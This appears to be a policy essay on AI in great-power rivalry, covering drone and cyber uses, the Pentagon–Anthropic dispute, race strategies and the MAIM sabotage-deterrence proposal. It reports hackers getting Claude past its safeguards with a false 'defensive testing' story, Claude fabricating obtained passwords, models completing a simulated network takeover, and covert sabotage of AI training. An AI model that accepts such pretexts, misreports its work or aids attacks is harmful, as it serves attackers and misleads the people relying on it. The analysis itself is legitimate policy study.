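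In June 2025 Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 drones into Russia in trucks and attacked several air bases. The service said that when some drones lost their signal, AI software took over and flew them along a planned route. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials thought the number was closer to 20. The targets included bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, so cheap drones with modest software have already damaged part of a nuclear power's forces.

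In these cases a person still chose the target or the route. A stronger AI could search for targets by itself and coordinate many drones at once, so the number of trained pilots would no longer limit the size of an attack. Because the software for this has to run on a small chip inside the drone, restrictions on the largest models would do little to stop it.

### Influence campaigns

AI makes propaganda cheaper by writing and translating posts and producing fake pictures and video. In October 2025 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described more than 50 fake accounts on X that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. During the Israeli air strikes of June 2025, the accounts posted about the bombing of Tehran's Evin prison while it was still happening, and shared a video of the explosion that the researchers believe was made with AI. Citizen Lab thought an Israeli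 government agency or its contractor was the most likely operator, but could not prove it.

The campaign seems to have attracted few real followers. This is a common weakness of such operations, because using AI to write more posts doesn't ensure that people read them. More capable systems might be more dangerous in private, for example by talking to one official or soldier for months and adapting to that person's beliefs. Such conversations would also be harder for researchers to detect, since they find fake networks largely by studying public posts.

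### Cyber operations

In November 2025 Anthropic reported what it considered the first large cyber-espionage campaign carried out mostly by AI. The company was highly confident that the hackers worked for the Chinese state. They used Anthropic's model Claude against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with humans stepping in at only a few important decisions in each operation. The hackers had told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm.

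Claude also sometimes made things up, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to verify its account. The company has an interest in showing that its models are powerful and that it catches those who misuse them, though it was also admitting that its product had helped a foreign government to spy.

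Controlled tests are easier to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to complete takeover. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to carry out the attack. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release, was the first model to complete it. Mythos succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. A few weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts.

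The simulation showed that a model can carry out dozens of connected steps without a human, which earlier systems could not do. This is not evidence that Mythos could take over a well-guarded military network, because the simulated network had no defenders watching it and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra suggests that newer models are more capable still.

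Skilled people have always been the scarce resource in cyberattacks. If AI can do most of the work, the number of attacks a state can run will depend more on its computing power than on how many hackers it has trained.

### Who benefits first from cyber skill

Attackers and defenders both start by looking for flaws in software. An AI that finds a flaw has done most of the work needed to repair it and much of the work needed to exploit it. Anthropic said that Mythos found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Whoever found it first could have fixed it or secretly exploited it.

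Defenders have some advantages. They have the source code, can search it openly, and can check new software before anyone installs it. Over many years, this could leave far fewer flaws for attackers to find.

In the short run, attackers may do better than defenders, because software fixes take time to reach every user. Suppose an AI finds a flaw in software used by a thousand hospitals. The manufacturer might fix it in a day, but some hospitals will take months to install the update, and others run equipment too old to be updated. The update also shows attackers where the flaw was, and they need only one hospital that hasn't installed it.

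A lot depends on who gets the best models first and how long their lead lasts. If software companies have them a year before hostile intelligence services do, they can fix many of the worst security flaws, but a few weeks would help much less. GPT-5.5's result suggests that such a lead can be short, though OpenAI is another American company, so its progress is weak evidence of how soon China would catch up.

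### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The companies that build the leading American models also set terms for their use. The Chinese hackers broke Anthropic's terms, and the company could ban their accounts only after it noticed. The US government instead disputed the terms.

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts of that dispute that both sides agreed on. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than the public, allowing it to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited only a few uses, including mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used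 Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do.

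On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger and the other as essential.

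Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. The attack on Iran began the next day, and the military still used Claude in it.

The formal designation followed in March. In a memo justifying it, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed with each other.

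In California, Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She found no evidence that the company could sabotage a model already in use. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed Claude, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. She struck down the designation made under one of the laws but accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

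On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon believed its contract allowed. To the majority, it did not matter whether the company's motives were good. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed, and Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

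Lin's findings seem a good answer to the fear that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a battle. They are less reassuring about the next model, because Anthropic's training will influence what it refuses, and tests may not reveal every refusal. Still, a buyer who knows about a restriction in advance can choose another supplier. It is harder to decide whether the Pentagon may also stop its contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work.

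Supporters of the government think it must have this power. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military cannot base its plans on a vital supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Seventeen former national security officials disagreed in a brief described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, warning that companies would stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could get them blacklisted.

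For now, the Pentagon is winning in practice. In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities" (quoted in Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*). The appeals court's ruling does not stop other federal agencies from using Claude.

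On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). News outlets had reported no decision by 4 December.

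Whatever the courts decide, a military can avoid one company's limits by buying from another. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that no other vendor had raised its concerns. Anthropic's refusal to support autonomous weapons should therefore not reassure Beijing. The Pentagon lost time and money over the refusal because Claude was hard to replace on classified systems, and Michael has said that the Pentagon will never again depend on a single model.

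### Restricted models and everyone else

Companies also decide who can use their most dangerous models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, through which it gave Mythos to selected organisations for defensive work instead of releasing it to the public. The partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and about forty other organisations that build or maintain important software. The aim was to let them fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

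Anthropic also briefed senior US officials and gave government partners access. Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun to deploy Mythos only weeks after Trump's ban. She found it hard to reconcile this with the claim that Anthropic was a threat to national security. In May, Michael explained the deployment by calling Mythos a "separate national security moment" because it could find and fix cyber vulnerabilities.

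The NSA protects American networks and spies on foreign ones, and the reports do not establish which of these it uses Mythos for. Other governments can hardly be sure that it uses Mythos only for defence, so a programme meant to make software safer may still worsen the security dilemma.

Countries without a frontier model still get some of the benefit. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, the update protects a ministry in Nairobi as well as one in Washington. But nobody in the programme is likely to check the Nairobi ministry's own tax software, or the control system of a local dam, for flaws. Those systems could stay vulnerable while more governments acquire AI that can attack them.

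Such countries have several options, none very good. They can ask for access, as Britain in effect did when its AI Security Institute tested Mythos, but few have an institute that an American company would trust with such a model. They can buy access to models on general sale, but these may refuse advanced cyber work. They can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nobody can take these away once a country has them, but they tend to be weaker than the best closed models, and attackers have them too.

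A government that depends on a foreign AI supplier also risks losing access. The US government used a single social media post to tell its own agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic could challenge that in court. A foreign government cut off by Washington or by a company might have no court to go to. Fear of losing access might also lead it to give way in an unrelated dispute. In terms of Fearon's model, the supplier would have gained bargaining power without threatening to fight.

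## The case for getting there first and keeping the lead

A government that fears depending on a rival's AI can try to build the best AI itself. The dominant version of this idea in American debate is that the United States and its allies should reach superintelligence before China and then stay ahead. Some supporters mainly want to win, while others think that only a country with a comfortable lead can be careful without falling behind.

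### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He argues that superintelligence would give its owner billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones. If they worked on weapons, they could make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. Yet the ground war lasted only 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost over 3,000. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided bombs, night sights and reconnaissance. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even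 against a nuclear power. This is the most disputed part of his case.

The comparison is imperfect. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition's troops were also much better trained. The coalition had already built its weapons, whereas a lead in AI is at first only a lead in software. Even such a lopsided victory left Saddam Hussein in power for another twelve years.

Aschenbrenner then argues that China could win. He thought in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) had not yet grasped the importance of AGI. Once it did, it could build power stations and data centres faster than the United States and steal the algorithms. A Chinese victory frightens him because superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Past dictators relied on soldiers and police who might turn against them, but robots would obey. He says his worry goes beyond a preference for American values. He doesn't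 know which values are right, so he wants people to remain able to correct their mistakes.

He also thinks a lead would make AI safer. With a lead of only two months, the United States would rush through an intelligence explosion for fear of China. With two years, it could "cash in" some of the lead, for example by stopping for six months to make sure its systems were under control. He considers a treaty fanciful, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it. He would instead have the United States wait until it is clearly going to win and then offer China a deal. China would accept rules on safety and nonproliferation, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs.

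### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei has made a similar case in milder terms. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage over its rivals, including military superiority, and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American performance at lower cost in early 2025, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that limits on selling chips to China now mattered even more.

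In *2028* (2026), Anthropic says it wants American models to be 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028. It argues that if a Chinese company had built Mythos first, the CCP would have been the first to use it to find flaws in other countries' software. It also argues that a close race would push companies to release models without proper safety tests. Unlike Aschenbrenner, Anthropic expects a continuing contest rather than a conclusive win for either side, so the democracies would have to keep renewing their lead.

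By September Amodei also wanted the leaders to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that companies admit independent evaluators, and that companies in democracies then agree on limits to the pace of progress, which would slow training but not stop it. Their governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

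In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes him as wanting a lead "as large as possible". These demands are consistent with his slowdown plan, because a leader can slow down without losing its place only if its pursuer is far behind or slows down too. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China carried on regardless.

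### The Trump administration's position

Trump wants to keep America's lead in AI without slowing development. Chen, in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI as Cold War*, reports that Trump responded to Amodei's essay by blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerating the risks, and said that he wanted to keep America ahead. His administration's stated goal is "global AI dominance", and its 2025 action plan, *Winning the Race*, treats much regulation as an obstacle. Rendall and colleagues say that the administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

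A congressional commission had gone further in 2024 by recommending a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely, whom Mateusz cites, found that the commission gave no evidence that China was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

### Four premises

People who want to race rely on four claims, though they don't always state them:

- Someone will build superintelligence whatever the United States does.
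- Whoever builds it first will gain a lasting edge.
- The United States can hold its lead until then.
- It will use its power well.

Mateusz makes a similar division and notes that most debate is about whether to race, while the other assumptions get less attention. Any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, given that factories, energy, alliances and logistics matter too. Anthropic thinks a government could put a new AI capability into the field in weeks. That is plausible for hacking, which needs only software, but much less so for missiles, which have to be manufactured.

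### How far behind is China?

The claim that the United States can hold its lead is the easiest of these to check. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. The article adds roughly two months to that estimate, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for a while and Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Chinese companies have published many of their models as open weights, so a terrorist group or a small state can be nearly as close to the frontier as China, but Anthropic reports that these companies now seem to be keeping their best models private.

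China would be further behind if its companies couldn't learn from American ones. The American think tank IFP estimates that the top US companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power, that alone should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks Chinese companies make up half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. ChinaTalk suspects they gain a little more ground in other ways, such as buying the same training data months later at a fraction of the price. It calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader.

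If these estimates are right, the United States could slow down and probably stay ahead. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same amount of time, American companies could give up half their computing power and lose only about three months. If they instead held back each new model for six months, Chinese companies would learn from it six months later, and the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its companies without first reaching an agreement with China.

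That favors Amodei's plan, but the evidence on distillation is thin, and IFP had to rely on a few examples such as DeepSeek's own experiments. Past data also come from a period when the leader kept advancing, so they are a poor guide to how fast China would progress if the leader nearly stopped.

### Chips

The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. Aschenbrenner doubted in 2024 that this would be enough. China could already make decent chips, and he thought it had a good chance of making them in large numbers within a few years. China still seems a long way from large-scale production. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which projects that Huawei's chips will provide only 4% as much computing performance as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic benefits when its Chinese competitors lack chips,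 but executives at leading Chinese AI companies also say the shortage is holding them back.

Chinese companies have found ways around the controls. US prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The controls do not prevent this because US export law covers the sale of chips, not their remote use.

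Trump's policy on chips doesn't match his talk of winning. He has kept the controls on the best chips but is willing to sell China Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful model. NDTV reported that, as of September 2026, his administration had not taken tougher measures against smuggling in Southeast Asia or sanctioned Chinese companies for distillation. One reason is that China could restrict exports of the rare earths that American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. American data centres also depend on Chinese components, which further limits how hard the United States can press China's AI industry.

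Chip policy probably matters far more to the lead than safety rules do. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the rules safety advocates want would reduce it by 1% or 2%. Export controls could determine whether the advantage is 30-fold or 1.7-fold, according to the summary in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. On IFP's scaling, the larger advantage would mean a lead of about 16 months and the smaller one a lead of two or three months, before any copying. Alexander calls it inconsistent to oppose safety rules for fear of China but support selling it chips, and these estimates support his charge.

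### Copying and theft

American companies have tried to make distillation harder. ChinaTalk describes one campaign in which Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges with American models, mostly to learn software engineering and other long tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers collect 90% to 99% less data, though it expects them to find ways around the safeguards. Coding is especially hard to protect because customers have to see the code a model writes, and anyone can test whether it works. Coding is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

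Stealing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, would be worse, because anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Aschenbrenner warned that security at American companies was so poor that China could steal the weights of an AGI and start its own intelligence explosion. He pointed to earlier thefts of chip designs from Nvidia and Google. Outsiders can't easily tell how well the companies protect their weights today.

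A theft would erase the United States' lead in software but not in chips. With a sixteenth of the computing power, China could run far fewer copies of the stolen model and far fewer experiments. Aschenbrenner fears that it might still overtake the United States by taking fewer precautions. If the United States spent billions developing a model and then failed to guard it, it would have paid for its rival's superintelligence.

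### Is China racing?

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that the CCP was mobilising "vast national resources" to catch up with and surpass the United States. According to Anthropic, the Chinese military sees AI as its means of overtaking the US military.

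None of this shows that China is racing to superintelligence. A country can want better factories, drones and surveillance without trying to build a machine that outthinks everyone. Mateusz found in early 2025 that the CCP was mostly interested in particular uses of AI, and Anthropic, in its own account of the government's "AI+" programme, stresses adoption across the economy. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that claims of a Chinese race to superintelligence come almost entirely from "US-associated actors".

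Some of those actors profit from the story. At the start of Trump's second term, Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement that read "America Must Win the AI War". In 2018 Zuckerberg told senators that limits on technologies such as facial recognition could leave America behind China. Commercial motives are a reason to ask for independent evidence, though they don't make a claim false.

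China's treatment of the H200 chip is better evidence of its expectations than speeches are. According to NDTV, Beijing has avoided the chip to develop its own industry. A government planning to compete for decades might well do this to avoid depending on its rival, but one that expected superintelligence to decide everything within a few years would surely take every good chip it could get.

Chinese commentary shows distrust of the United States, but not a plan to beat it to superintelligence. Chen reports that the state-backed newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back, and said shutting China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI. State media write to influence readers, so this is weak evidence of what the leadership intends.

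A personal blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, partly translated in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, may be more candid. Liu expects AI to take over his speciality within about a year, but says he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" because other companies would carry on without him. He also writes that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as bad as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies. Aschenbrenner reasons in much the same way about the CCP. But Liu is one engineer writing about companies, so his post offers little evidence about the Chinese state.

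Public evidence suggests that Chinese companies are competing hard and their government wants to lead in AI, but it doesn't appear to have a crash programme for superintelligence, though it could have a secret one. Aschenbrenner's argument doesn't require China to be racing yet. He expects it to start when AI's power becomes obvious, and a country seven months behind could join quickly. But if China isn't racing yet, American policy could affect whether it ever does, and Rendall and colleagues fear that talk of a race will provoke one.

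### How long a lead would be enough?

The required lead depends on how fast technology advances. If superintelligence fits a century of military progress into a decade, each year of lead equals ten years of ordinary progress. The table applies that rate to the leads discussed above.

| Length of lead | Where the figure comes from | Equivalent in ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Aschenbrenner's example of a lead too short for safety | Under 2 years |
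| 7 months | Epoch's average gap between US and Chinese models | About 6 years |
| 13–14 months | ChinaTalk's estimate of the gap without drafting | About 11 years |
| 12–24 months | Anthropic's goal for 2028 | 10 to 20 years |
| 24–36 months | Lead needed to match the Gulf War | 20 to 30 years |

At this speed, the present seven-month lead would be worth much less than the 20-year lead in the Gulf War. Aschenbrenner would reply that "mere months" could be enough if progress is faster still. For the two leads to be worth the same, military technology would have to advance about 34 times faster than normal, and nobody knows whether that is possible. In a report on whether to pace AI, IFP finds good evidence that companies are moving quickly towards fully automated AI research, but says the effect on the speed of progress is less well understood.

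A short lead could also matter without any new hardware. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligence might disable a rival's armed forces by hacking them. In an intelligence explosion, a seven-month lead might be long enough to do this. This is the best argument for taking a small lead seriously, though it assumes that the rival's most important systems can be hacked.

If the leader wants to delay for safety, its lead has to be longer than the delay, or the pursuer will get there first. Aschenbrenner's six-month stop would use up almost all of a seven-month lead. Amodei's extra year or two is longer than that lead, so his plan works only if China slows down as well, by agreement or because it loses access to American chips and models.

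### What would the winner do?

Even a secure lead would be worth having only if the leader used it well. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator in the United States, since robots that never disobey would follow the orders of any president, American or Chinese. Aschenbrenner trusts the US constitution. Amodei's company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, which suggests that he is less sure.

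Chinese leaders would have even less reason to trust the winner. Under Aschenbrenner's deal, they would have to rely on a promise of noninterference from a country that nobody could punish for breaking it. This is an extreme form of Fearon's commitment problem. If they expected to end up in that position, they might prefer to act while they still could. Aschenbrenner sees this danger and hopes an early offer would prevent "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage the Western projects.

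## The case for deterring a rival's bid by threatening sabotage

The second strategy relies on the sabotage that Aschenbrenner hopes to avoid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no great power would let a rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence, and that states can use this to keep the peace. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each state leaves its AI projects open to attack and knows that bidding for dominance would provoke an attack. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was head of Scale AI at the time.

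### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks and colleagues think that if the United States were close to building a superintelligence, China would want to stop the project. If the Americans kept control of the AI, they could use it to dominate China, and if they lost control, it could kill everyone. The United States would feel the same about a Chinese project. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* makes the same argument about Vladimir Putin, who has little chance of building a superintelligence first.

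The main target of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. The paper describes 10,000 copies of an AI that matches the world's best researchers and works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, they would produce a decade of advances in a year.

A state that wanted to stop such a project could choose from a ladder of increasingly drastic measures:

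1. Espionage against the developer's messages, phones and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders corrupt the training data, tamper with the model or make chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres, their cooling systems or nearby power plants.
4. Physical strikes on data centres or power plants.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

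Covert sabotage is easier than it sounds because training runs often go wrong on their own, so the developer may not suspect an attack. According to the paper, states would probably never need to bomb anything.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes ways to keep the standoff from turning into a war. Rivals would tell each other what would provoke each step of escalation, so nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of something bigger. They would build data centres far from cities and develop better cyber weapons as an alternative to missiles. They would also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Inspections would help states distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. AI inspectors might one day do this without revealing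 a company's secrets, by reporting only whether the company had kept to the rules.

*Superintelligence Strategy* presents the standoff as temporary. Ideally, it would give states time to build trust and ways of checking on each other. Eventually the states could develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision, and share the benefits.

### A prediction and a piece of advice

"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that states will sabotage threatening AI projects whatever anyone recommends, and says that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is already the default. It also advises states to organise this sabotage, by agreeing on rules and keeping AI projects vulnerable, so that it deters rivals without starting a war. The paper denies advocating attacks on anyone, and compares its work to that of the Cold War analysts who studied nuclear deterrence without wanting a nuclear war.

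Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the paper blurs the two claims. One defender of MAIM conceded in a comment on their article that the paper could have been clearer.

The advice depends on the prediction. If states are going to sabotage each other anyway, rules would make the sabotage less dangerous. If they are not, following the advice would leave the United States' most valuable projects exposed for little benefit.

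The advice has a drawback even if the prediction is right. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that developers protect their models against well-funded terrorists, but not against the best hackers of the most capable states. China could then see what American companies are doing and probably also steal their models. The defender in the comments accepts this and counts theft as a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two sides. Anyone who wants the United States to keep a long lead therefore has a reason to reject MAIM.

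### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name is a deliberate reference to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return, but the two work quite differently.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What does the threat put at risk? | The attacker's whole country | An AI project, and other assets as a last resort |
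| When does the other side act? | After a nuclear attack begins | Before the rival finishes its project |
| How visible is the trigger? | Radar and satellites can detect a missile launch | Spies have to judge how far AI research has advanced |
| Can the victim recover? | Not for a very long time, if ever | Probably, by repairing or rebuilding |

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics who say MAIM lacks the features that make MAD work. They say the comparison with MAD was only a teaching aid. Under MAD a state threatens to retaliate, whereas under MAIM it acts first, as the United States has done against Iran's nuclear programme. They call this pre-emption, though the strict term is prevention.

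Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a state could still retaliate after an attack by a powerful AI, but a state that sabotages the project before such an attack doesn't need to. They also point out that a victim may not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can deter even when nobody can trace it, because a developer who expects to be sabotaged has less reason to start.

Early, limited sabotage is meant partly as a warning that worse will follow. The warning is of little use if the rival mistakes the sabotage for a software fault or blames the wrong country. A saboteur can hide its involvement to avoid reprisals or reveal it to send a message, but it can't do both with the same attack.

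### Seeing a bid in time

A state can sabotage a dangerous project only if it knows about it. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that the United States and China could watch each other well enough. Spies can track chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that surprised American officials and developers. The United States might also see China stockpiling chips and suspect a bid for superintelligence when China was only planning a national cloud computing service.

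Arnold also worries that a breakthrough could happen faster than spies can report it, and that many laboratories may contribute to it. A spy who knows enough to judge a project may also know enough to help copy it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but MAIM makes a mistake more dangerous, because a state that has promised to attack could start a war by misjudging its rival, whereas a state that was only trying to keep up would waste money.

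Proponents also argue that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds this circular. A state must be able to see a secret project to threaten it believably, but it is relying on that threat to gain inspections. The state could instead threaten something unrelated to the project, but the target would have good reason to resist such blackmail. The proponents' argument does not resolve this problem.

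Good espionage might let at least one side watch its rival. Hendrycks and Khoja say that security at most AI laboratories is remarkably lax. Arnold agrees about American laboratories but thinks Chinese companies are much harder to infiltrate. Spying is easier for China, which also needs it more as long as the United States is ahead.

### The unclear red line

A threat works best when the other side knows what would trigger it. Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI offers no obvious trigger. If the United States moves towards superintelligence in many small steps, which strategists call "salami slicing", no single step may seem worth a war.

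Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as the line that would trigger sabotage. They argue that a line can be effective without being exact. American generals have suggested they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid. If a rival misunderstands the line, early sabotage would show where it is.

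They are right that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness, but their example of the power grid favours their argument, because a grid failure would be sudden and visible to everyone. A company automates its research gradually. Amodei warned in September 2026 that AI had begun to speed up its own development. If he is right, American companies have already moved some way towards the line, and it's hard to say which step should have provoked an attack.

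The line may also come too late, since MIRI notes that some people expect automated research to produce a superintelligence too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have this stage lasting months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier line if necessary. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the gathering of large numbers of them in data centres. Spies could far more easily detect a rival crossing that line, but enforcing it would mean giving up some useful AI as well.

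### When sabotage only delays

Even a successful attack might not stop a project for long. MIRI points out that developers monitor a model closely during training and can return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. MIRI's essay also draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. Both countries usually carried on at a slower pace, and no attack stopped AI development altogether. MIRI admits that this is a small sample, and the players were only guessing how well sabotage would work.

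Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise the deeper problem that a state has little reason to give in to the threat. If it gives in, it loses its AI programme, which is also what it would lose if it defied the threat and was attacked.

The threat of sabotage could be a weak deterrent even if sabotage usually succeeds. Suppose a state whose project is sabotaged loses only its investment. If sabotage succeeds nine times out of ten, racing is still worthwhile on average when the prize is worth more than nine times the investment. If it succeeds 99 times out of 100, the prize must be worth more than 99 times the investment. Leaders who believe they are competing for control of the world might accept either gamble, though MIRI acknowledges that cautious leaders might not.

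To deter a determined rival, a state would probably have to threaten more than the rival's AI project. Deterrence theorists distinguish denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from punishment, which harms whoever takes the action even if it succeeds. MIRI fears that MAIM would shift from denial to punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can help even if the rival races anyway. It could slow the rival and force it to spend money on protection. If it targeted only the riskiest methods, it might push developers towards safer ones. A rival that kept going despite repeated sabotage would also reveal its intentions.

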